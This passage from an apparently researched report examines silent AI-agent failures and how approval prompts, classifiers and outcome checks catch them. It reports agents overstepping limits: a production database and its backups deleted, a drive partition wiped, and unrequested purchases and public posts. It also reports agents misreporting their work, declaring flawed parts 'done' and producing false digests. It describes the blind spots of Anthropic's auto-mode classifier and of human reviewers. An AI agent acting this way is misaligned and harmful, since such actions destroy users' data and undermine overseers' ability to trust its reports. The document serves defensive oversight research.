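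A person reading the agent's output caught about 70% of the failures, typically because a daily digest seemed shallow or an expected analysis didn't arrive. Wu warns that this share may reflect an unusually attentive operator. It also depends on what the agent does. Someone reads a personal assistant's work every day, but nobody routinely reads 400 payment terms, so the office agent would lose the most effective way of catching its errors.

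Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's governance checks could have caught them. The checks that existed at the time would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13 of the 15. An office can therefore expect its checks to catch repeats of past silent errors much better than new kinds.

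Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper together. No independent reviewer checked the classifications, so they may partly reflect how Wu and Claude already understood the system.

### How an error turns into news

Four of Wu's incidents involved false but convincing output, including the invented "Hugging Face platform crisis". That one started when a malformed character cut short a request in a nightly job that summarised about 290 notes. The program printed the error to the same channel as its results, so the system stored it in place of the notes' main points. The model then had to find themes across those results, and a crisis at a technology platform was a plausible theme for a collection of failed requests.

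The model followed its instructions on the text it received. Wu's most important fix was one small code change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

A second incident could have led the user to do something harmful. The system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and told the user to give a system program full disk access. In a third incident, the model inferred from a list of research papers relevant to the user's software project that the project had been released to the public, and this claim appeared in a digest.

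In the fourth case, the error came from a backup routine, not from a false statement by a model. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, the routine sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. This passed casual inspection for weeks.

Apart from that review, these failures lasted hours or days, which is short compared with the backup fault. A person was reading the messages and knew enough to doubt them. Someone who didn't follow the AI industry might have believed in the platform crisis indefinitely. If the reader is another agent, or if later digests draw on a memory that includes this one, the false story can spread the way the wrong tax did.

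### England's lost COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England failed to pass on nearly 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests for up to eight days. Researchers have studied the consequences of this error more closely than those of almost any AI agent's mistake, though no AI was involved.

Laboratories reported positive tests to the agency every day. An automated process then added them to the national statistics and sent them to contact tracers, who asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) explains that the process used an old Excel file format with a limit of 65,536 rows. Once a file was full, the process left out any further cases. According to Digital Health, the health secretary blamed a "legacy system" that the government had decided to replace that July.

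Hardly anyone could have noticed the error. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) says all patients received their results as normal, so they had no reason to complain. The published daily totals ranged from 3,277 to 5,599 in the week before the discovery, which seemed plausible. The patients' contacts didn't know that anyone should have called them.

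The agency discovered the fault overnight on 2 October and sent the 15,841 missing cases to the tracers by 1 a.m. The daily loss had grown from an average of about 775 cases over the first five days (3,873 in total) to nearly 4,000 over the last three (11,968 in total). Finding the fault three days earlier would have prevented three quarters of the loss. A formula for harm that assumes the same loss every day would understate the benefit of finding such a fault earlier.

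Researchers disagree about how much harm the delay did. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas that happened to lose many cases with areas that lost few, and estimated that the fault led to 126,836 to 185,188 additional infections and 1,521 to 2,049 additional deaths. They advised against taking these figures at face value, because infections cross area boundaries and don't grow in a straight line. Public Health England called the estimates "misleading", according to City AM's *Excel glitch "propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic"*.

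Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, followed individual people instead. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracing took a median of six days for the delayed cases and three for the others. The people most at risk were those the uninformed contacts later met. Outside the household, 7.9% of these people caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

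The individual records are probably the better guide to the people they cover. But deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a small difference, and it couldn't count infections among contacts nobody had named. Several of its authors also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced Public Health England. So even with a known start date, a complete list of affected records and years of research, estimates of this silent error's effect on deaths range from nothing measurable to about 2,000 deaths.

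### A database deleted in nine seconds

The worst loud failures can be over before anyone has time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment at the software company PocketOS in 2026. The agent used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed destructive changes to the live system. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and every backup stored at the same level.

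An instant alarm would not have helped, as in the invented deletion without a backup. Recovery depended on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't reach. A silent error also contributed to the loud one. The token had carried too much power since it was issued, and nothing had drawn attention to that. Wu's failed backups could have combined with a deletion in the same way. A company may think a deletion is reversible and learn only afterwards that its last good backup is two months old.

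Other loud failures turned out differently. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an environment while fixing a bug, which took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a user's entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

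| Failure | Time until someone noticed | Harm | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Almost none | Loss of the live database and its backups | Only what survived in a separate copy |
| Kiro outage | Almost none | About 13 hours without a service | The service came back, but not the lost hours |
| Lovable's reversed check | Until after 170 applications had gone live | 18,697 user records exposed in one of them | The code, but not the exposure |
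| England's lost cases | Up to eight days | Late tracing, with a disputed effect on deaths | The records within hours, but not the delay |
| Wu's failed backups | Less than 60 days | No recent copy if the original had failed | Future backups, but not the missed ones |

In these cases, the silent failures were easier to repair only in the sense that someone could correct the code, records or permissions once they knew about the problem. They couldn't undo what had happened in the meantime.

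### Errors that nobody has found yet

All of these delays come from errors that somebody eventually found, so they understate how long silent errors last. Suppose a new system makes two silent errors a week, and people always find one after a week and the other after a year. A study of the system's first eight weeks would include seven of the eight short-lived errors and none of the long-lived ones, so the average delay in its data would be one week.

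The system Wu studied had been running only since early March 2026, and the last incident in the study dates from 2 June, so no failure could have stayed silent for much more than three months. The 60-day maximum is therefore weak evidence of how long failures might stay silent in a system that has run for two years. Wu acknowledges that the true maximum is unknown.

The way researchers choose incidents affects the results in other ways. Wu included only failures with a silent period, so the study doesn't measure what share of all failures are silent. Bajaj's sources are more likely to cover serious harm, and 81% of the 36 incidents rank as high or critical in severity. A wrong payment term that costs a company a little interest each month would probably not reach a court or a newspaper, however long it lasted.

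Wu proposes that every incident report state how long the failure was silent and who noticed it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws on two public databases that don't record how much autonomy the agent had, whether an approval step existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. Until incident reports include these details, an office estimating its own costs should treat published detection delays as minimums, especially for records that nobody regularly reads.

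## Whether reviewers catch errors when asked to approve

Of the 21 production agent systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), 15 asked users to approve individual operations while the agent worked. A detectability rule would reserve such requests mainly for actions whose errors nobody would notice later. The main objection is that reviewers may not notice those errors in the request either. For example, a wrong payment term of 60 days looks as normal on an approval screen as it does in the database.

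### Visible at review, visible afterwards

The objection applies to some silent errors but not to others. An error may or may not show in the request, and people may or may not notice it afterwards, which gives four combinations:

| | People soon notice the error afterwards | Nobody notices the error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The error shows in the request | Deleting a table called "live_website_orders" | Opening a folder of salary data to anyone who has the link |
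| The error doesn't show in the request | Deleting a table called "tmp_04" that the website still reads | Setting 400 payment terms to 60 days when the contracts say 30 |

Approval helps most in the salary folder case. The request shows the folder and its new setting, so an attentive reviewer has enough information to refuse. If the reviewer approves it, nothing breaks and nobody complains, because everyone who should have access still has it.

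A reviewer can also stop the deletion of "live_website_orders", but the deletion would set off an alarm anyway, so approval adds little if there is a recent backup. A reviewer can learn nothing from the name "tmp_04", so a backup protects that table better than approval does.

The objection applies fully to the payment terms, because neither the reviewer nor anyone else later sees a problem. Approval could make matters worse, since the office would have a record that a person had checked the terms.

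An office can change which combination an error belongs to. If the request lists each customer's contract term next to the proposed one, reviewers can spot the wrong payment terms as easily as the salary folder. In the cost rule, what the request shows affects the catch rate, and what people notice afterwards affects the detection delay.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about descriptions of agent failures. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These are opinions, not measurements, but they count against assuming that severe failures will be loud. Users who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than did users who hadn't. Experience may have taught them what to look for, or users who missed a failure may not have known they had experienced it.

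### Commands that look dangerous

In the largest test of human approval, the errors were visible in the request. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

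Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier, which looks for irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The software developer Simon Willison noted that auto mode would not have stopped the other 11%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A person who reviews only what an automatic filter lets through may therefore catch a smaller share than their overall catch rate suggests.

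Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the study to explain a change to its own product and promotes auto mode as a way to get more work out of its agents. The setting was also artificial. None of the testers' own code or data was at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on their own live database. The comparison also omits how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%.

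Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The most important limitation for the office agent is that the test used commands that looked dangerous. The test is good evidence that people often approve commands they could have recognised as harmful, but it does not measure how often they catch plausible wrong data, where even a careful reader may find nothing suspicious.

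### What the classifier can't see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

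In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

All 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, so the 17% figure only describes how well the classifier catches mistakes that people also caught.

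The classifier described in that article reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps malicious text on a web page from reaching the classifier. But the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. It would have the same problem with a payment term, since its input would include the "60 days" in the tool call but not the contract that specifies 30.

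Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if someone examining one important change does much better than the testers did while working through a series of prompts. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### Actions that nobody asked for

Some unwanted actions look helpful instead of dangerous. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions, or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

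One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. The third group decided in advance whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

When asked about an overreaching action, the first group approved it 40.3% of the time, the second 46.1% and the third 66.8%. The third figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the first two groups decided on all 7 actions, while the third saw a request only where they had chosen "ask". The third group's "never" rules had already blocked 31 overreaching actions, and their "act freely" rules had let 15 through.

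Counting every overreaching action, whether a person or a rule decided on it, removes this selection problem. By that measure, the first group blocked about 60%, the second 54% and the third 40%. The gap between the first and third groups remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the one between the second and third did not. Setting rules in advance was therefore associated with weaker protection. Participants themselves approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead in the third group, and the experiment can't show why they approved so many.

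An approval was not always a mistake, however. Participants approved 84% to 100% of the requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, which a traveller could reasonably want even without having asked for it. They approved only 21% to 48% of the requests to post publicly about the trip. Yan's measure shows whether people held the assistant to its assigned tasks, which isn't quite the same as whether they caught errors.

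### Work that looks correct

The test closest to the payment terms comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect but passed the checks.

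Participants had the full list of requirements, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They still fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. When the checks failed, participants readily recognised that the code was faulty.

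Participants didn't seem to know when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better predictor of misses than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time.

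Skill also mattered. The 7 advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the 6 beginners fixed 17%, while frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference. An office should therefore choose reviewers who know the subject over those who know the agent. A contracts clerk, for example, may review payment terms better than the engineer who set up the agent.

The catch rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a single average may be misleading even for one type of work. In the invented payment-terms example, approval broke even at a catch rate of about 17%, so a rate of 39% would comfortably justify a $20 review, but 8% would not.

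### Approval fatigue

Catch rates also fall as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance stayed the same.

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the actions were fine. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

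Practitioners describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People probably overstate how careful they are, so actual reviewing may be worse than the survey suggests. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A request to update customer records is a write, but updating them is the office agent's job, so reviewers would expect it.

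Fatigue and poor approval requests both contribute to actual damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a reviewer stops a bad command.

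In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over several months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

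Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation for why reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented less. The agents' submissions hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The researchers also argue that reviewers with good reasons to trust the agents would have approved more without commenting less. This argument is weak, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. All the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

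A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, reviewers would need frequent reminders that the agent can be wrong, which a reliable agent rarely provides.

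### Asking less often

Participants in Yan's experiment did not catch more when they received fewer requests. The decline that Anthropic measured suggests they would, since fewer requests should raise the catch rate if fatigue lowers it. Participants who set rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but blocked less. Those whose requests first went through a model received 10 and approved slightly more overreaching actions than participants who decided on everything.

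Neither result rules out a benefit over a longer period. Participants in Yan's experiment spent only about two minutes setting rules and answering requests, so they had little time to tire. The groups also differed in more than the number of requests. A fair test would run for hours or days, vary only how many harmless requests a reviewer sees, and hide the same errors among them.

For rules to reduce the number of requests, people must also be willing to decide in advance. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation was overreach, 23 of 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was understandable because they couldn't know which actions the assistant would attempt, but it left them with most of the reviewing.

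### Reviewing plans

A person could instead review the agent's plan before any work begins. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently engage more with plans. But someone might reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch errors. Anthropic didn't test whether people find errors planted in plans.

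Plans also don't show errors that the agent makes while carrying them out. "Update each customer's payment term to match the contract" is a good plan, but the agent can still misread the contracts.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that an agent's sensible process can give people false confidence in its answer. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Of three experimental summaries, participants found the most errors with one that set out the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process.

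The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a reason to measure how many errors reviewers catch, not just how quickly they work or how much they like the interface.

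In these studies, people checked answers that an agent had already produced, whereas an approver decides before an action takes effect. The difficulty is similar because both have to find a small error in a record that mostly looks right. In one early trial, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

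### Showing consequences

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the most direct test of what an approval request should show. Many of its harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

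Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens, and half of the requests they saw were harmful:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 76.7% |
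| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do | 75.8% | 81.7% |

According to the statement for the auditor's file, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would now send it to the auditor. The statement didn't cover whether this broke the user's instructions, which appeared above it on the screen.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The statement of consequences may have added to it, but the evidence is weaker. After adjustment for differences between the scenarios, the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

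These catch rates are probably higher than an office would see. A reviewer has more reason to stay alert when every second request has a problem than when every fiftieth does. Hossain and colleagues also didn't preregister their analysis. The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in practice a program has to work out the consequences. In a separate test, the researchers' program flagged 107 of 120 violations. If such a program misses a violation, the screen may describe a harmful action as if nothing were wrong.

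### Showing the change itself

A related idea is to show the reviewer what an action changes instead of the command that changes it. Zhong and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's Codex. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and it requested approval for a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The command changed "hello" to "replaced". Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

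Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user accepts them. The agent works as if the changes had already happened. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can reject the changes. Because YoloFS can't hold back some effects, it prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, such as those containing passwords.

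The YoloFS evaluation included 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In 8 of these, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, so they remained for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required less input from the user while matching the usual success rate. The evaluation did not measure whether people who see the changes stop more harmful changes than people who see the commands.

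For the payment terms, a before-and-after view would show "30 days" changing to "60 days" 400 times. A reviewer who expected the agent to correct a few addresses would immediately notice that something was wrong, but one who expected new payment terms would have to know what the contracts say to catch the error. The office could add a third column with the term from each signed contract, which would make the error obvious in every row. But software that can fetch the contract term can itself compare it with the new one.

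## Turning silent failures into loud ones

Instead of requiring approval, an office can change its systems so that a wrong payment term sets off an alarm or is easy to undo. In the invented figures, a $1 check that found wrong terms within a day saved more than a perfect reviewer would have. But that check could rely on the contracts, which record the right answer. Other checks have to compare the agent's work with a less reliable standard, and the choice of standard determines which errors they find.

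### Reading a record back

The simplest check is to reread a record after the agent has written it. This is useful because a tool's reply doesn't always match what the tool did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) studies cases such as when a server carries out a request but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees a timeout. If the agent tries again without checking, a customer may get two welcome messages, or the company may record the same invoice twice.

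After an unclear reply, their program waits briefly and checks the record before retrying. If the change is there, it reports success; otherwise, it resends the request with a key that lets the server recognise a repeat. In a simulator with frequent faults, an agent that always retried duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on another. With the check, the figure was 20% on both, though each percentage comes from only 25 runs.

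Reading back can mislead in two ways. Many services keep several copies of their data, so a read straight after a write may reach a copy that doesn't have the change yet. The check can also be too shallow. If it only tests whether the invoice's row exists, a row with no amount will pass. Someone therefore has to list every field that must be right for each kind of action.

Even a thorough read wouldn't catch the wrong payment terms, because the agent meant to write 60 days and did. Reading the record back helps when the agent is wrong about what it did, and some agents need this more than others. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the final state reduced agents' incorrect claims about outcomes overall, but made no difference for a GPT model that already reported outcomes cautiously.

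*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested what happens when an agent must look at its work before declaring it finished. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, from written specifications. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times in each of three conditions, for 156 attempts per condition. A silent failure was a valid part that the agent declared done even though it failed at least one requirement.

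| Condition | What came before the claim "done" | Silent failures | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The agent wrote the code once and never saw the part | 22 of 156 | 64.1% |
| Enforced measurement | The agent had to see measurements of its final version | 5 of 156 | 77.6% |
| Separate checker | One model played planner, coder and checker, and the checker judged the measurements | 4 of 156 | 61.5% |

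The measurements covered properties such as volume and hole position but never included the target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification. The checker's 4 is less impressive than it looks because that arrangement declared only 57% of attempts done, compared with 81% under enforced measurement. It mostly failed loudly, by producing no valid part, and it also held back 11 correct parts.

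The order of measuring and claiming seems to be what matters. In a further test, agents got the same measurements but could change their code and declare it done without measuring the new version. There were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 in the earlier test. That difference could be chance, and two of the models ran the two tests months apart. But only 68% of "done" claims were true, down from 96%, and that gap is far too large to be chance.

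Measurement alone wasn't always enough. One agent noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required length, but still declared the part done. To prevent this, a check outside the agent has to compare the result with the requirement and reject any result that falls short.

### Comparing the result with the approved change

EffectMatch makes silent failures loud for changes to databases and other business systems. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to mark an invoice as paid. The company approves, but the database has a trigger, a stored rule that makes further changes automatically, which also inserts a notification. The agent did only what the company approved and the database reports success, but it now contains a change that nobody approved.

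EffectMatch approves outcomes instead of actions. For a database, it works as follows:

1. Before anything runs, the application lists the exact changes it will accept, called A. Here, A contains one change, from "pending" to "paid". The approval covers one execution and lapses if the situation changes, for example if the company blocks the vendor.
2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the action could make a lasting change. If it can't, the action doesn't run.
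3. The action runs inside a transaction that EffectMatch holds open, so everything is still reversible.
4. EffectMatch collects all the changes, including the trigger's, into a second list, E.
5. If E is complete and equal to A, EffectMatch commits the transaction. Otherwise it rolls everything back.
6. It saves the decision, so that later steps don't carry on as if the action had succeeded.

If EffectMatch can't establish that E contains every change, it classifies the result as indeterminate and blocks the work that depends on it.

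The largest test used 206 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers replayed each task's recorded tool calls three times normally, three times with a write left out and three times with a write duplicated. They compared EffectMatch with two simpler rules:

| Out of 618 runs each | Commit everything | Discard the work on any tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run, correct result committed | 618 | 597 | 618 |
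| Missing write, wrong result committed | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Duplicated write, wrong result committed | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Tool errors were a poor guide to whether a result was correct. When a change is duplicated, the system may carry out a valid command twice without raising an error, and the error rule committed every wrong result that duplication caused. It also discarded 21 correct results because the agent had hit an error, even though it then recovered. The remaining omissions and duplications left the final data correct, and EffectMatch rightly committed those.

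But for these 206 tasks, A came from a saved clean run of the same task. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch enforces a right answer once it has one, but an office usually doesn't have one in advance. For 12 of the business tasks and 3 database tasks, the researchers worked out A beforehand from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch committed all the correct runs and rejected all 144 runs with a wrong result. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel the unshipped part of an order. The approved result was a cancelled phone case, a refund of 35 and no change to the delivered phone, so EffectMatch rejected a refund of 36.

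The researchers had planted all of these errors. When live agents did six of the tasks, they reached the right result in all 108 runs, so EffectMatch had no errors to catch. EffectMatch initially failed to save the correct result in 3 of its 54 runs, and the researchers fixed this by changing what happened when the agent finished.

In a smaller experiment, researchers prepared 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, though one action in each pair had a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, let both actions through in 8 pairs and withheld both in 30, so it allowed 8 hidden side effects and held up 30 harmless actions. No approver could have told the paired actions apart beforehand, but comparing the results after execution distinguished them in all 38 pairs.

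For the payment terms, somebody would have to approve a rule such as "each term must match the signed contract", and a program would use that rule to produce 400 expected values. If the agent supplied those values itself, the program would be comparing the agent's 60 with another 60 from the agent, which wouldn't show whether 60 was correct.

### Totals and allowed ranges

Sometimes nobody can say what the right result is, but the office knows a condition it must meet. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) describes checks that test whether a value falls within a range or a permitted set. The limit can depend on other values in the row, as when a customer can't return more items than the company shipped. A fixed range would stop a payment term of 600 days but not one of 60. A rule that also used the customer type might stop both.

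Checking figures against a printed total can expose errors that look plausible on their own. *TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) uses this check when extracting election results from scans of old printed registers. The program adds up a candidate's votes in a county and compares the sum with the printed total. If the two match exactly and other evidence supports its reading of the total, it accepts the column. If they differ but a second reader confirms every figure, it releases the column with a flag, because the mistake is probably the printer's. It withholds the rest. Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, it accepted 2,042, flagged 118 and withheld 41. The researchers could test 934 of the accepted sums against official returns, and 933 matched.

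The program never changes a digit to make a sum work, because a value chosen to fit the total would hide every other error in the column. An office should be equally strict with an agent, because an agent that learns a total is off by 30 could make it match by changing the wrong record.

Checking a total won't catch two errors that cancel out, or a column of votes filed under the wrong candidate. If the agent swapped two customers' terms, the number of customers on each term would still be right. A pass is also weaker evidence when the underlying work is bad. On some poor scans, 23 columns from other text-reading programs passed the check, and all 23 were wrong.

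### What happens when a check fails

The same kind of arithmetic can check information that an agent receives. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query a service. They sent each one requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, and 11 of the 15 mishandled at least one request without returning an error. The chemistry database ChEMBL ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

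Nothing in such a reply looks wrong, but further queries can expose it. Suppose an agent asks how many tumour samples passed quality control. If N is the count that the service returns, then:

N(tumour, passed) + N(tumour, not passed) = N(tumour)

If the service ignores the quality filter, the left side comes out too large. The researchers built this test into a program called SilentGuard and tried different responses to a failed test. They used seven open-weight models and simulated services, where they could plant faults and knew the right counts.

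| Response to a count that fails the test | Wrong answers, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

The warning alone did almost nothing to prevent wrong answers, although the agents evidently registered it. Their stated confidence fell, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped a great deal on average, but some models still gave a wrong answer more than half the time. With a similar permission but without the test, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

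Only enforcement outside the model was reliable for every model. The harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls, withheld the count and rejected any answer that relied on an unverified count. Newer models needed this too. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 2.3%, 35.9% and 45.1% of runs when they had a warning and permission, but in no more than 1.4% of runs with enforcement.

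SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. When there was a fault, the open-weight models reported in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Without a fault, their accuracy didn't change. Dip and colleagues also tried a version that repaired the count by another route. It recovered more correct counts, but on new types of fault it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified, which a user would probably trust more than an unchecked number.

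In a separate test on nine of the real APIs, agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut their wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Nearly all of that reduction came from a much simpler rule, which rejects any filter name missing from the API's published list. The rule is again fail-fast design, and the APIs' owners could adopt it themselves.

An office should therefore set up its contract check to stop the batch when terms don't match. If the check only sends the agent a result showing 400 mismatches, the agent may mention this in its report and finish the task anyway.

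### Looking for unusual runs

Another approach looks for unusual behaviour in the record of an agent's run rather than in the data. Pathak and colleagues trained classifiers that were 98% accurate on the stock-market assistant. One that learned only from normal runs was 96% accurate, which is useful because an office has plenty of normal runs and few labelled failures.

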